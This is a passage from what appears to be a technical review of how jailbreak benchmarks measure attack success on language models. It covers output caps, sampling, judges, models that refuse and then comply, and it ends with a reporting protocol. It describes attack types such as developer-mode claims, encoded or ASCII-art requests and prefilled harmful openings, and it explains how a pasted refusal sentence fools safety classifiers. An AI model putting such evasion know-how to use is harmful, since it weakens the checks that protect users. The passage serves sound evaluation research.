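Cutting off a model's thinking early and then prompting it for an answer can change its decision, and therefore p, whereas a cap that takes effect after the model has decided only hides text. Ri and colleagues measured the effect of cutting thinking short in four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them written as jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake.

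One study cut each passage of thinking to a fraction of its natural length, forced an answer and measured the attack success rate (ASR). It also made the models think past their natural stopping point by blocking the token that ends the thinking. For GPT-OSS-20B, more thinking lowered ASR but also led to more refusals of harmless prompts. For most of the other models, more thinking tended to raise ASR. Thinking past the natural stopping point changed little.

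A test that shortens thinking to save tokens would therefore make GPT-OSS-20B look more harmful than it is in normal use, and would tend to make the other models look safer. These errors can occur even when every answer is complete and judged correctly, so the censoring formula doesn't cover them.

The effect is limited because most decisions to refuse or comply don't depend on the thinking. When Ri and colleagues compared 32 responses per prompt with thinking and 32 without, the majority outcome was the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. They could also predict refusal or compliance fairly well from the model's internal state at the first thinking token. The predictions scored between 0.84 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

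A further test suggests that whether a model refuses is often settled early in its thinking. The test kept the first 20% of a passage of thinking, sampled eight final responses from that point and calculated 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. The result is 0 if all eight responses agree and 1 if they split evenly. The average was below 0.2 for every model. If all the prompts had the same split, a value of 0.2 would mean that about 5% of the responses disagreed with the rest.

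Responses from the same starting point can agree with each other and still differ from the outcome after full thinking, so comparing success rates at different lengths gives better evidence about the effect of a limit. That comparison set lengths as fractions of each passage's natural length. A fixed limit of 512 tokens would leave short passages intact and cut long ones severely, so its effect could be larger or smaller than these results suggest.

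An earlier experiment on DeepSeek-R1 is harder to interpret because it varied the output cap without separating the two effects. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Output Length Effect on DeepSeek-R1's Safety in Forced Thinking*, made the model begin every response with thinking and tested caps of 256, 512 and about 8,000 tokens, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9. The prompts came from a collection of more than 100,000 that covered many kinds of attack. A judge developed by their own company, HydroX AI, scored each response's safety from 0 to 1.

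Shorter responses scored as less safe overall, but the direction of the effect depended on the attack. Longer outputs scored as safer for attacks that hide words in ASCII art and for those that claim a special developer mode. For requests in code or in other languages, safety scores fell as the cap rose above 512 tokens.

Li and colleagues attribute the improvements to self-correction and suggest that longer outputs give some attacks more time to take effect. They recommend setting the output cap according to the type of attack. Censoring can explain much of this pattern without any change in the model's behaviour. A model may spend its first 500 tokens decoding a request written in code, so that harmful content becomes visible only later. Under another attack, the model may discuss the request early in its thinking in a way that the judge scores as unsafe, and refuse only after token 512.

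The same applies to their observation that thinking takes up a smaller share of longer outputs, which they interpret as a shift from structured reasoning to direct answers. Suppose the model always writes 600 tokens of thinking and then a 400-token answer. The output is 100% thinking with a cap of 256 or 512 tokens and 60% thinking with a cap of 8,000, even though the model behaves the same way each time.

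Li and colleagues don't explain how they scored responses that ended while the model was still reasoning. There were probably many of these at 256 tokens, so the lower safety scores for short outputs may partly reflect how the judge treats unfinished reasoning. Cutting the 8,000-token responses at 256 and 512 tokens and scoring them again would help settle this. If the new scores matched those from the capped runs, that would mean the cap had only cut the text short.

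### Models for which length is part of the input

Diffusion language models start with a fixed number of blank positions, chosen by whoever runs the model. They fill these in over many steps, often several at a time and in an order that depends on the settings, rather than writing from left to right. The chosen length therefore influences every token, so a 128-token response is not the first 128 tokens of the 1,024-token response to the same prompt.

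In *TrustLDM*, Mo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested four such models (LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5, LLaDA-MoE and Dream) at lengths of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens. They took harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, set the temperature to 0 and used GPT-4o as the judge. When the models received only the request, about 1% of responses were harmful at 128 or 256 tokens and about 14% at 1,024.

The model wrote a different response at each length, so p itself may have changed. Mo and colleagues suggest that longer responses give the model more opportunities to drift into unsafe content. With an ordinary chat model, such a rise could instead come from harmful text that a shorter cap had cut off.

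Attacks that fixed some text around the blank positions in advance produced a different pattern. With misleading text after the blanks, the rate of harmful responses peaked at around 512 tokens, reaching 75% in one condition, and dropped sharply at 1,024. With fixed text both before and after the blanks, it peaked at around 256. The long responses contained repetition and meaningless tokens, so the models had become less coherent, and the lower rates were not a sign of better safeguards.

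The number of filling steps may have contributed. Their experiments used 256 steps by default. If they kept that number for every length, the models filled one position per step at 256 tokens and four at 1,024, and filling several positions at once can make a text less consistent. The experiment would then show the combined effect of a longer response and more positions filled per step.

For these models, a tester can't estimate F(T) by cutting long responses, because the cut text would differ from what the model writes when asked for a short response, so each length needs its own run. Length is then a setting that changes the probability of harm, like temperature or top-p, and a test at 256 tokens describes a deployed model only if users also get responses generated at that length.

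## Responses that refuse first and comply later, or the reverse

A short output cap causes little error when the opening of a response shows how it will end, but some responses change course. A model may refuse and then supply the instructions anyway, or agree to help and then refuse a few sentences later. A judge that relies on the opening will count the first response as a refusal and the second as a successful jailbreak.

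### Four orders and their borderline cases

Call the content that would actually help someone with a harmful goal the substance of an answer. Most responses then fit one of four cases:

- **Refusal throughout:** the model declines and never supplies the substance.
- **Compliance throughout:** the model supplies the substance without declining.
- **Refuse-then-comply:** the model declines and later supplies the substance.
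- **Comply-then-refuse:** the model goes along with the request and later declines, either before or after supplying some of the substance.

Responses with warnings, partial answers or safe alternatives are harder to classify. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules given to annotators who tested the classifier of the same name, which labels refusals and harmful responses separately. Under these rules, a response counts as a refusal if the model declines outright, redirects the user to something else, or answers some parts of a request and refuses others. A response that refuses and then answers does not count, and nor does an answer that includes disclaimers, is written as part of a story, or does the task badly.

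Under the rule on partial answers, a WildGuard "refusal" can contain harmful content, so a tester can't calculate ASR as 100% minus the refusal rate. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts such responses in their own category, partial compliance. It labels each response by the content it provides, regardless of whether the response says it will refuse or comply, because the two often differ.

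Disclaimers cause less disagreement. Mazeika and colleagues also count an answer with disclaimers as a success if the model still carries out the harmful behaviour. A response such as "I cannot help, but here are some general principles" is harder to classify. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, counts it as compliance only if the principles are concrete enough to advance the harmful request. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) similarly counts an on-topic answer without usable details as a refusal.

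Models that don't comply with a harmful request often help with something safer instead, so a long text after a refusal is weak evidence that the model later complied. Li, Wang and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, and 39% of the responses that didn't comply contained substantial help with something safer. Their judge, GPT-5.5, matched human labels 95% of the time on whether a model had complied, but only 83% of the time on whether a refusal contained a safer alternative.

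*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) deliberately uses the opposite of WildGuard's rule. It counts a response as a refusal if the model declines in any sentence, even if the requested content follows. This suits a study of refusal wording, but a safety test with the same rule would record every response that refuses and then complies as safe.

Other responses neither refuse nor comply. In one experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth*, a Llama model explicitly refused in 31.8% of responses, and the judge counted 4.7% as successful attacks. In most of the rest, the model analysed the request without carrying it out. Counting every response without an explicit refusal as a success would have given an attack success rate of 68.2%.

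### How the label depends on the judge and the cap

The table applies when the output length cap falls after the opening but before the response switches between refusing and complying. Phrase matching searches all the text it receives for a refusal. The content judge flags a response only if it contains the harmful content requested, and the comply-then-refuse response refuses before giving any.

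| Response | Phrase matching, short cap | Phrase matching, full output | Content judge, short cap | Content judge, full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal throughout | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Compliance throughout | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful if the substance starts before the cap | Harmful |
| Refuse-then-comply | Safe | Safe | Safe | Harmful |
| Comply-then-refuse | Harmful | Safe | Safe | Safe |

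Only the content judge with the full output classifies all four correctly. Phrase matching on the full output would also fail if the model supplied the substance and then refused. *SafeSteer* (2026) uses this kind of matching and counts a response as a refusal if a listed phrase appears anywhere in it. *Depth, Not Breadth* avoids the problem by searching only the first 400 characters, on the grounds that a response that complies and then refuses should not count as a refusal. But that rule also misses a refusal that comes after the first 400 characters and before any substance.

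A model might refuse in its first 60 tokens, make general remarks until token 200, and then provide the requested content. Or it might agree to help in its first 60 tokens, make general remarks until token 200, and then refuse without having provided any of that content.

| Text the judge receives | Refuse-then-comply, phrase matching | Refuse-then-comply, content judge | Comply-then-refuse, phrase matching | Comply-then-refuse, content judge |
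|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 tokens | Safe | Safe | Harmful | Safe |
| First 150 tokens | Safe | Safe | Harmful | Safe |
| First 512 tokens | Safe | Harmful | Safe | Safe |

In the refuse-then-comply response, the first 50 tokens contain only the refusal, and the next 100 add remarks that a careful judge should label harmless. The harmful content comes later, so JailbreakBench's default cap of 150 tokens would cut it off, while HarmBench's cap of 512 would include it. If the remarks continued to token 600, HarmBench would miss the harmful content too.

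Phrase matching wrongly scores the comply-then-refuse response as a success when the output limit is 50 or 150 tokens, but scores it correctly at 512. A content judge makes the same mistake if it is instructed to anticipate harm. *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) caps responses at 100 tokens and has its judge count a response as harmful if it is heading towards harmful information. This rule compensates for the cap when a model complies slowly, but it would probably also flag a response that was about to end in a refusal. It wouldn't help with the refuse-then-comply response, whose first 100 tokens give no sign of the later compliance.

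The effect on a whole benchmark depends on how common each order is. Let C be the share of responses that comply throughout, R the share that refuse and then comply, and A the share that agree and then refuse before supplying anything. The true per-response success rate is C + R. Phrase matching gives C + A under a short length cap, an error of A − R. On the full output it gives C, an error of −R. A content judge with a short cap gives at most C.

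With C = 10%, R = 4% and A = 6%, the true rate is 14%. Phrase matching with a short cap gives 16%, which looks accurate even though it mislabels 10 of every 100 responses. Phrase matching on the full output gives 10%. A content judge with a short cap also gives 10% if it catches every response that complies throughout.

### Whether judges recognise compliance after a refusal

A full response helps only if the refusal at the start doesn't mislead the judge. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by instructing an uncensored chat model to begin with a refusal and then carry out the harmful behaviour. They ran five judges on the responses.

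| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Refusal phrases from AdvBench | 45.2% |
| Llama Guard | 50.8% |
| GPTFuzz, a small trained classifier | 68.9% |
| GPT-4 with the judging instructions from PAIR | 89.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 95.7% |

If every response carried out the behaviour as intended, accuracy here is the share of harmful responses that the judge caught. Phrase matching scored 45.2%, whereas it agreed with human labels about 70% of the time on an ordinary set of responses, so these responses were much harder for it. Even the 45.2% is misleading. Phrase matching was right only where the refusal used wording that wasn't on its list, so a more complete list would have scored lower.

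The test may overstate how well the HarmBench classifier performs. Mazeika and colleagues trained it partly on responses generated from hand-written templates, which may have included the same pattern as the test responses. Natural responses could also switch between refusing and complying less clearly than responses written for the test.

More recent results show that one refusal sentence can mislead a trained classifier. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) added a refusal sentence to the start of 282 harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. They tried three different sentences and counted a failure if any of them changed the classifier's label from harmful to harmless. WildGuard labeled 67.4% of the original responses harmful. It failed on 37.7% of the 282, which is more than half of those it had caught. Three neutral sentences, including one about the capital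 of France, changed the label for only 0.7%.

When WildGuard's harm label changed, its refusal label also changed from compliance to refusal about 62% of the time, so its labels often violated the rule that its annotators had followed. More complete refusals had a stronger effect. Adding "I cannot." changed the label for 4.6% of responses, while adding "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request." changed it for 37.7%.

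A judge can also miss harm when the model provides harmful content first and refuses afterwards. On another dataset, the smallest version of Llama Guard 3 changed its label for 39% of harmful responses when they ended with a refusal. But two classifiers trained on a wider variety of safe responses failed on only about 5% when the refusal came first, close to their failure rates with neutral sentences.

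Feng and colleagues trace the weakness to training data. WildGuard's training set contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled harmless. WildGuard's definition partly guarantees this, because a response that refuses and then supplies harmful content doesn't count as a refusal, so the count doesn't show how many harmful training responses contain a refusal sentence. The experiment that added refusal sentences is better evidence, although pasted refusals may affect a judge differently from ones the model wrote.

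General-purpose models used as safety judges have a similar weakness. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that superficial additions to a response, such as an apology, can change their verdicts.

### Why safety training makes the opening a poor guide

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. The probability of a harmful response is

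P(harmful response) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening).

Training can make harmful responses rare by reducing only the probability of a harmful opening. Suppose that probability falls from 0.8 to 0.001, while the probability that a harmful opening leads to a harmful continuation stays at 0.9. The share of harmful responses falls from 72% to 0.09%, but a response that opens harmfully is as likely to continue that way as before.

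Qi and colleagues compared Llama 2 and Gemma models before and after safety training, using harmful answers to 330 requests. The next-token probabilities of the two versions differed far more at the start of these answers than later. They also forced the models without safety training to begin with a refusal. This cut the share of harmful responses from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama 2, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma, depending on the refusal's wording. In ordinary text, people who decline a request rarely go on to fulfil it, so training a model to start with a refusal is often enough to make the rest of its response safe.

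The same experiments show that an opening refusal can be a good predictor of a harmless response. When Qi and colleagues forced the safety-trained models to begin with a refusal, none of the responses were harmful. But the link is fragile, because it depends more on how ordinary text tends to continue after a refusal than on safety training's effect on later tokens. Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No, of course I can!* that fine-tuned models can learn to refuse first and then answer.

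A compliant opening predicts the rest of a response less reliably than an opening refusal does. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama 2 model gave a harmful response 42% of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57% of the time. A judge that flagged every response with such an opening would have reported a 100% success rate in both cases.

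Better training can widen that gap. Qi and colleagues trained the model further on examples that begin with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. Afterwards, when they supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the model gave harmful responses only 3% to 5% of the time. But if a model trained this way takes 60 tokens to start refusing, a phrase-matching test with a 50-token cap will count the response as a successful jailbreak, and could miss most of the improvement.

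Newer work supports this finding and suggests that the weakness is avoidable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe response. With a standard method, the effect largely faded after the opening, but training in stages raised the average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state distinguishes harmful responses more clearly as they get longer. This signal barely appears at the tokens the model generates, but it is strong when researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. A model can therefore have the information needed for a late refusal and still continue the answer.

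Developers can also change how a model words its refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that models refuse more harmless requests when their training examples put the refusal sentence at the start rather than in the middle or at the end. Training on explanations with no refusal sentence reduced those errors and kept safety about the same. A model trained this way might decline without using any phrase on a tester's list. According to Li, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 0% to 4%. Testers who rely on phrases like "I'm sorry" to detect refusals would now miss many of them and count them as successful attacks.

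### How often current models refuse and then comply

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often current models refuse a harmful request and then fulfil it. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts, 601 of them from harmful-request benchmarks, to six current commercial models. Two language model judges labelled each reply by the content it delivered, with labels such as complied, partial and refused, but these labels don't separate the four orders of refusal and compliance.

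A reply that refuses and then answers in full will therefore probably get the same label as one that complies from the start. The labels of Li, Wang and colleagues don't distinguish the two either. A tester could look for such replies by searching those labelled as complied for refusal sentences, then checking whether the refusal or the answer came first.

Kazdan, Yu and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, an older open model, before any fine-tuning. When they forced it to begin its responses to 300 harmful requests with a refusal, 3.67% of the responses (about 11) were still harmful. Without a forced opening, the model refused 90.67% of the requests. If natural refusals led to harm as often as forced ones, the model would refuse and then comply in roughly 0.9067 × 3.67%, or 3.3%, of all responses.

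The 3.3% estimate for responses that refuse first and comply later is probably too high. When the model was forced to open without refusing, 87% of its responses were harmful. Applying that rate to the 9.33% of requests the model didn't refuse adds 8.1%, for a total of 11.4%, but the measured total without forced openings was 8.7%. The model may abandon forced refusals more easily than natural ones, although with 300 requests the difference could also be chance.

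Howard and colleagues provide indirect evidence that open models rarely refuse first and comply later. Their system identifies refusals by their openings, and they added a new opening to its list only if WildGuard classified nearly all responses that began with it as refusals. The system then preserved almost all greedy refusals on seven models. But their main experiments limited responses to 128 tokens, so they would have missed compliance that started later. They would also have missed compliance that WildGuard overlooked, and in tests by Feng and colleagues, refusal sentences misled WildGuard more often than any other classifier.

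The size of the resulting bias in published success rates is unknown without values for R and A. Phrase matching on full outputs misses the share R, which makes the rate too low. With a short cap, the error is A − R, so the rate could be too high or too low. The experiments with forced openings used plain requests rather than jailbreaks, which could make either order more common.

Even a small R, the share of responses that refuse and then comply, could matter to an attacker who retries. If a tester read 300 complete responses and found none of this kind, R could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. If R is 1% for a given request, an attacker who tried 100 times would probably get at least one such response, and a judge that stopped reading at the refusal would record none of them.

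## What a safety benchmark should run and report

A benchmark that covers both ordinary users and persistent attackers needs to report a per-response rate and an any-of-k rate, along with the settings used for each. Publishing the settings takes almost no extra work, since the tester had to choose them anyway. Most of the added work is in generating more and longer responses and having people check the judge.

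### A protocol

These steps apply once the attack prompts are finished. The benchmark should separately record the queries, helper models and computation used to find those prompts.

1. Sample responses at the settings users get, and publish the temperature, top-p, top-k, any penalty for repeated words, and the system prompt. These settings change p, the probability that one response is harmful, and a strict top-p rule can reduce it to zero. If users can change the settings, test the most dangerous permitted combination as well.

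2. Add one greedy response per prompt as a control. It lets another laboratory check that it has reproduced the set-up, and it allows comparison with older benchmarks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends deterministic decoding in this role, but not as the only test of a model that normally samples.

3. Let responses run to their natural end. If that is too expensive, publish the output cap and the share of responses that reached it without a harmful label, because more text could have changed those labels to harmful. Check the context window too, since it limits the prompt and response together. Two of the three target models in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* had a window of 2,048 tokens, and one attack put twenty example exchanges before each request, which may have left little room for an answer.

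4. Choose the number of attempts in advance and collect all of them, even after a success. If a prompt has p = 0.5 and the tester stops at the first harmful response, the share of harmful responses collected for that prompt averages about 69%, not 50%. A test that does stop early should report only an any-of-k rate.

5. Send the original requests without the attack, using the same settings and number of attempts. Otherwise nobody can tell how much of the success came from the attack's wording and how much from repetition.

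6. Give the judge the original request and the whole response. Publish the judge's version, instructions, temperature and input limit. If a judge guided the search for attack prompts, use a different one for the final test, because the search may have found prompts that exploit the first judge's mistakes.

7. Have people check the judge on responses from this test, since error rates change with the model and the attack. They should read a random sample of the responses it passed and as many flagged responses as possible, starting with prompts that have only one flag.

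8. Report per-response and any-of-k rates, with confidence intervals that treat each prompt as one unit.

9. Publish the label of every response, grouped by prompt. Other researchers can then calculate the rate for any smaller number of attempts. The responses themselves may be too dangerous to publish, but trusted researchers could use them to test other judges and shorter caps.

### A model results table

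All the figures in this table are invented. They describe a test of one model with 200 attack prompts, each based on a different request.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Decoding | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, no top-k (service defaults) |
| Attempts | 20 per prompt, no early stopping |
| Output cap | 4,096 tokens; 38 of 4,000 responses (about 1%) reached it without a harmful label |
| Judge | Temperature 0; received the original request and full response |
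| Greedy rate | 10.0% (6.6% to 14.9%) |
| Per-response rate | 11.8% (8.4% to 15.1%) |
| Any-of-10 rate | 27.4% (21.9% to 33.0%) |
| Any-of-20 rate | 35.0% (28.7% to 41.8%) |
| Any-of-20 rate after human checks | 30.5% (24.5% to 37.2%) |
| Per-response rate without the attack | 0.6% (0.2% to 1.0%) |
| Any-of-10 rate without the attack | 4.5% (2.4% to 6.6%) |

The judge flagged 470 of the 4,000 responses, a per-response rate of 11.8%. Of the 20 responses to each prompt, it flagged none for 130 prompts, one for 30 prompts, six for 20 prompts, and 16 for the remaining 20 prompts. If all 38 unfinished responses had turned harmful, the per-response rate would have been 12.7%, so the length cap had little effect on it.

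Human checks matter more for the any-of-20 rate than for the per-response rate. Thirty prompts had only one flagged response each, and people who read those responses found nine of them harmless. Removing those nine flags lowers the any-of-20 rate by 4.5 points but the per-response rate by only about 0.2 points. If time for human checks is short, these single flags are the best ones to check.

The intervals are wide because 20 responses to one prompt provide much less information than single responses to 20 prompts. Treating all 4,000 responses as independent would give a per-response interval of 10.8% to 12.7%, less than a third as wide as the one in the table. Testers commonly use the bootstrap to get the correct interval. They draw 200 prompts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, keep all 20 responses to each, and calculate the rate. After 1,000 such draws, the middle 95%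 of the results forms the interval. Ehghaghi and colleagues resample whole behaviours this way.

By contrast, Monteuuis and colleagues calculate their intervals as if every combination of prompt and random seed were an independent trial. If 10 prompts with five seeds each give 40 successes out of 50, that method gives an interval of 67% to 89%. But if the five runs of each prompt always agree, the experiment has only 10 independent results, and the interval should be 49% to 94%.

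The same problem arises when a benchmark turns one request into many attack prompts. The unit should then be the original request, because a model that is weak on one request may fail under several attacks. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), which describes a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, calls this practice "bulking". As a remedy, it lists reporting the number of original prompts and the number of templates separately.

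In the invented test, collecting 20 responses per prompt instead of one lowers the standard error of the per-response rate only from 2.3 points to 1.7, while collecting one response to each of 4,000 prompts would lower it to 0.5. Estimating the any-of-k rate requires repeated responses, so a benchmark could send many prompts once and a random subset of them many times.

### How to spend 2,048 tokens

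A tester with a fixed token budget has to choose between many short responses and a few long ones. Suppose p is 10%, and the judge can recognise half of the harmful responses from their first 150 tokens, 90% from their first 512 and all of them from their first 2,048. Suppose also that the judge makes no other mistakes and that every response reaches its token limit. A budget of 2,048 tokens then allows 13 responses of 150 tokens, four of 512 or one of 2,048.

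Each short response has a 5% chance of revealing harm, so the chance that at least one of the 13 does is 1 − 0.95^13, or 49%. For the four medium responses, the chance is 1 − 0.91^4, or 31%. For the single long response, it is 10%. Sampling short responses finds the most failures because the judge is only twice as likely to recognise harm in a 2,048-token response as in a 150-token one, while the longer response uses almost fourteen times as many tokens.

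On average, the tester who uses short responses measures a per-response rate of 5%, half the true rate of 10%. The any-of-k rate is also too low. For 13 attempts it comes out at 49%, but the chance of at least one harmful response in 13 complete attempts is 75%.

Adding prompts reduces random error but not the error from the length cap. If a tester generates 2,048 tokens for each of 100 prompts, all with p = 10%, the root-mean-square error in the per-response rate is 5.0 percentage points with short responses, 1.7 with medium ones and 3.0 with long ones. With 1,000 prompts, the error stays at 5.0 points for short responses but falls to 1.1 for medium ones and 0.9 for long ones. Medium responses are therefore best for the smaller benchmark and long ones for the larger.

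These calculations usually overstate the compute needed to allow long responses. Most responses to harmful requests are refusals, and a refusal may end after 50 tokens whatever the cap. If 90% of responses are 50-token refusals and the rest are harmful responses that would run to at least 2,048 tokens without a cap, the average response is 60 tokens long under the short cap, 96 under the medium one and 250 under the long one.

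The judge also uses compute. In the experiments by Ehghaghi and colleagues, the target models' responses averaged 180 to 320 tokens, but the judge's input averaged 1,800 to 2,200 because it included instructions and other text. Suppose the judge is as large as the target model and reads 1,750 tokens in addition to each response. One short attempt then uses 1,870 tokens in total and one long attempt uses 2,250, only about 20% more.

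The table shows how many responses fit in the budget and the chance of finding at least one harmful response. The last column uses a budget of 24,310 tokens, enough for 13 short attempts, including the judge's input.

| Output cap | Every response fills the cap | Refusals end after 50 tokens | Refusals end after 50 tokens, judge included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 tokens | 13 responses, 49% | 34 responses, 83% | 13 responses, 49% |
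| 512 tokens | 4 responses, 31% | 21 responses, 86% | 12 responses, 68% |
| 2,048 tokens | 1 response, 10% | 8 responses, 57% | 10 responses, 65% |

When refusals end early, testing with the medium cap finds harm more often than testing with the short one. If the judge's compute is also counted, testing with complete responses is nearly as good at finding harm as testing with medium ones, and it also gives the correct success rate. Processing input text is faster than generating new text, so the actual compute used probably falls between the last two columns. Results for a model that writes long, harmless alternatives instead of short refusals would be closer to the first column.

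A tester who can't finish every response can finish a random sample of them. In the earlier example of 100 capped responses, the judge correctly flagged 10 and another 30 were unfinished, so the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 40%. If the tester lets the model continue 10 of the 30, chosen at random, and three turn harmful, scaling up gives nine harmful responses among the 30 and an overall estimate of 19%. The sample has to be random because continuing only the responses that seem likely to turn harmful would make the estimate too high, and skipping those that open with a refusal would miss any that comply later.

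### Where published advice conflicts

The clearest disagreement is about the target model's temperature. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that papers need not report it, but they also describe ASR as sensitive to temperature in their methods section and call reporting it good practice in their checklist.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat the temperature, decoding method and maximum number of tokens as part of the system under test. On that view, changing the temperature changes the system, so a success rate reported without the temperature is incomplete. Ghosh and colleagues require AILuminate testers to use the temperature and other options users get by default, or those the developer clearly recommends for the purpose.

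The evidence favours reporting the temperature. Monteuuis and colleagues measured a shift of up to 18 points, enough to change the result of many comparisons, even if nobody can predict its direction. A flat average can also mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature while the per-response rate stayed nearly constant. Omitting the temperature may matter little when a paper reports only a per-response rate, but an any-of-k rate is hard to interpret without it.

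In their 2026 position paper, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues recommend sampling responses instead of decoding greedily, generating full responses instead of short ones, and reporting results from one attempt separately from results from many. The evidence is stronger for some of these recommendations than for others.

The third has the strongest support, because extra attempts add both real successes and false positives. A table that mixes the two kinds of result can therefore rank attacks by how many attempts they made.

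Sampling is the better choice for a model that samples in use, because it gives an unbiased estimate of the success rate and because repeated attempts need varied responses. But switching from one greedy response to one sampled response may hardly change a benchmark's average, as the earlier experiments by Beyer and colleagues suggest.

The evidence for generating full responses is mixed, since caps of 256 tokens or more hardly changed the average ASR in Shukla and colleagues' test. A laboratory that wants to save computation could first compare full and capped responses on a sample of prompts, and adopt a cap only if the results agree for each model.

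Advice also differs on how many responses to collect. Luo and Gowda recommend a fixed three, but a tester can instead choose the number based on how rare a failure the test must find. If each response has a small probability p of being a failure, about 3/p responses give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A tester concerned about failures in one response out of 200 therefore needs around 600 responses to the same prompt.

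Researchers also disagree about whether to combine the results into one score. Ghosh and colleagues give each system an overall grade from Poor to Excellent and a grade for each type of hazard, so that people without technical training can make decisions such as whether to buy it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* warns that a single indicator can hide differences in compliance, severity, cost and sensitivity to settings.

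A single grade is useful for a buyer with one use in mind. It is a poor basis for judging which of two models is safer in general, because their ranking can reverse when attackers make many attempts instead of one. Two grades, one for a single attempt and one for a stated number of repeated attempts, would be nearly as easy to read and would show such a reversal.

### What current benchmarks disclose

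AILuminate version 1.0 tests exchanges of one prompt and one response. Its score is a per-response rate, the percentage of responses that break its rules. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that an expert who adapts attacks to a particular model would get a much higher rate.

The rule about default settings makes AILuminate more realistic than a benchmark that always uses greedy decoding. To repeat a test, a reader still needs the actual values, because developers can change their defaults. Another rule helps buyers more directly by requiring developers who advertise a result to keep the system prompt, model weights and safety features the same as in the test.

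Ghosh and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty: the choice of prompts, mistakes by the judge, and variation between responses to the same prompt. Their error bands cover only the judge's mistakes, which they expected to be the largest source. Repeating a random subset of prompts would show how much responses to the same prompt vary.

MLCommons has also developed a jailbreak benchmark. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes a draft version, 0.5, which tested 39 text models with 1,200 requests. The benchmark sent each request first in its original form and then in several attack versions, and collected one response to each. On average, 79.9% of responses to the original requests were safe, compared with 60.1% under attack. The paper does not report the temperature, output cap or number of repeated attempts for the target models.

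Goel and colleagues also say that an auditor should receive records including random seeds, the judge's configuration, hardware and software versions, and a log of prompts and responses. Their list omits temperature and the output cap, though the log would let an auditor look for responses that stop mid-sentence. Goel and colleagues state that their grades don't measure risk, partly because an attacker needs only one success.

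Their disclosure about the judge is much better. On a set of human-labelled examples, the judge caught 82.9% of harmful responses and flagged 29.7% of harmless ones. The correction for judge errors in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* requires both figures. The judge flagged 39.9% of responses under attack, so the corrected rate is (0.399 − 0.297) / (0.829 − 0.297), or about 19%. If the error rates apply to the whole test, the attack produced about half as many harmful responses as the judge flagged.

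The judge's error rates on the labelled examples can't apply to the original requests. At those rates, it would flag at least 29.7% of any set of responses, because it flagged 29.7% of the harmless examples and a larger share of the harmful ones. It flagged only 20.1% of responses to the original requests, so its false positive rate must have been lower there than on the labelled examples, which included attack prompts. Some of the 19.8-point gap between the two tests could therefore come from the judge making more mistakes on responses to attack prompts.

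Goel and colleagues expect their grading method to compensate for much of the judge's error, because it compares every model with a reference model that went through the same process. That works if the judge makes similar mistakes on both models. But Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues compared judges and found that the gap between two judges' results varied from model to model, which suggests that a judge's mistakes often differ between models.

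To reduce this uncertainty, Goel and colleagues suggest setting a target for the judge's accuracy before the test. The tester chooses the largest acceptable error, the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and how common a judge's mistake must be before the strictest form of the guarantee applies. People then label responses until the results meet the target. Goel and colleagues report that stopping at that point often requires about one eighth as many human labels.

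*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test of four leading models under identical conditions. The test estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A cost estimate directly accounts for repeated attempts. Readers need to know what "reliably" means to interpret it, because a prompt that works once and one that works nine times out of ten can have very different costs.

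Developers also publish jailbreak results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, and the meaning of those results depends on the same details. For example, "2% of attacks succeeded" could mean that 2% of single responses were harmful, or that 2% of requests produced a harmful response at least once in 100 attempts. The second result would be far more reassuring. A system card should also say whether the test included the public service's filters, since these can block a harmful response after the model writes it.

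### When a cheap greedy test is enough

A full protocol is too slow to repeat after every small change to a model. During development, a greedy test with one response per prompt is useful because most differences between two versions come from the change itself rather than from random sampling.

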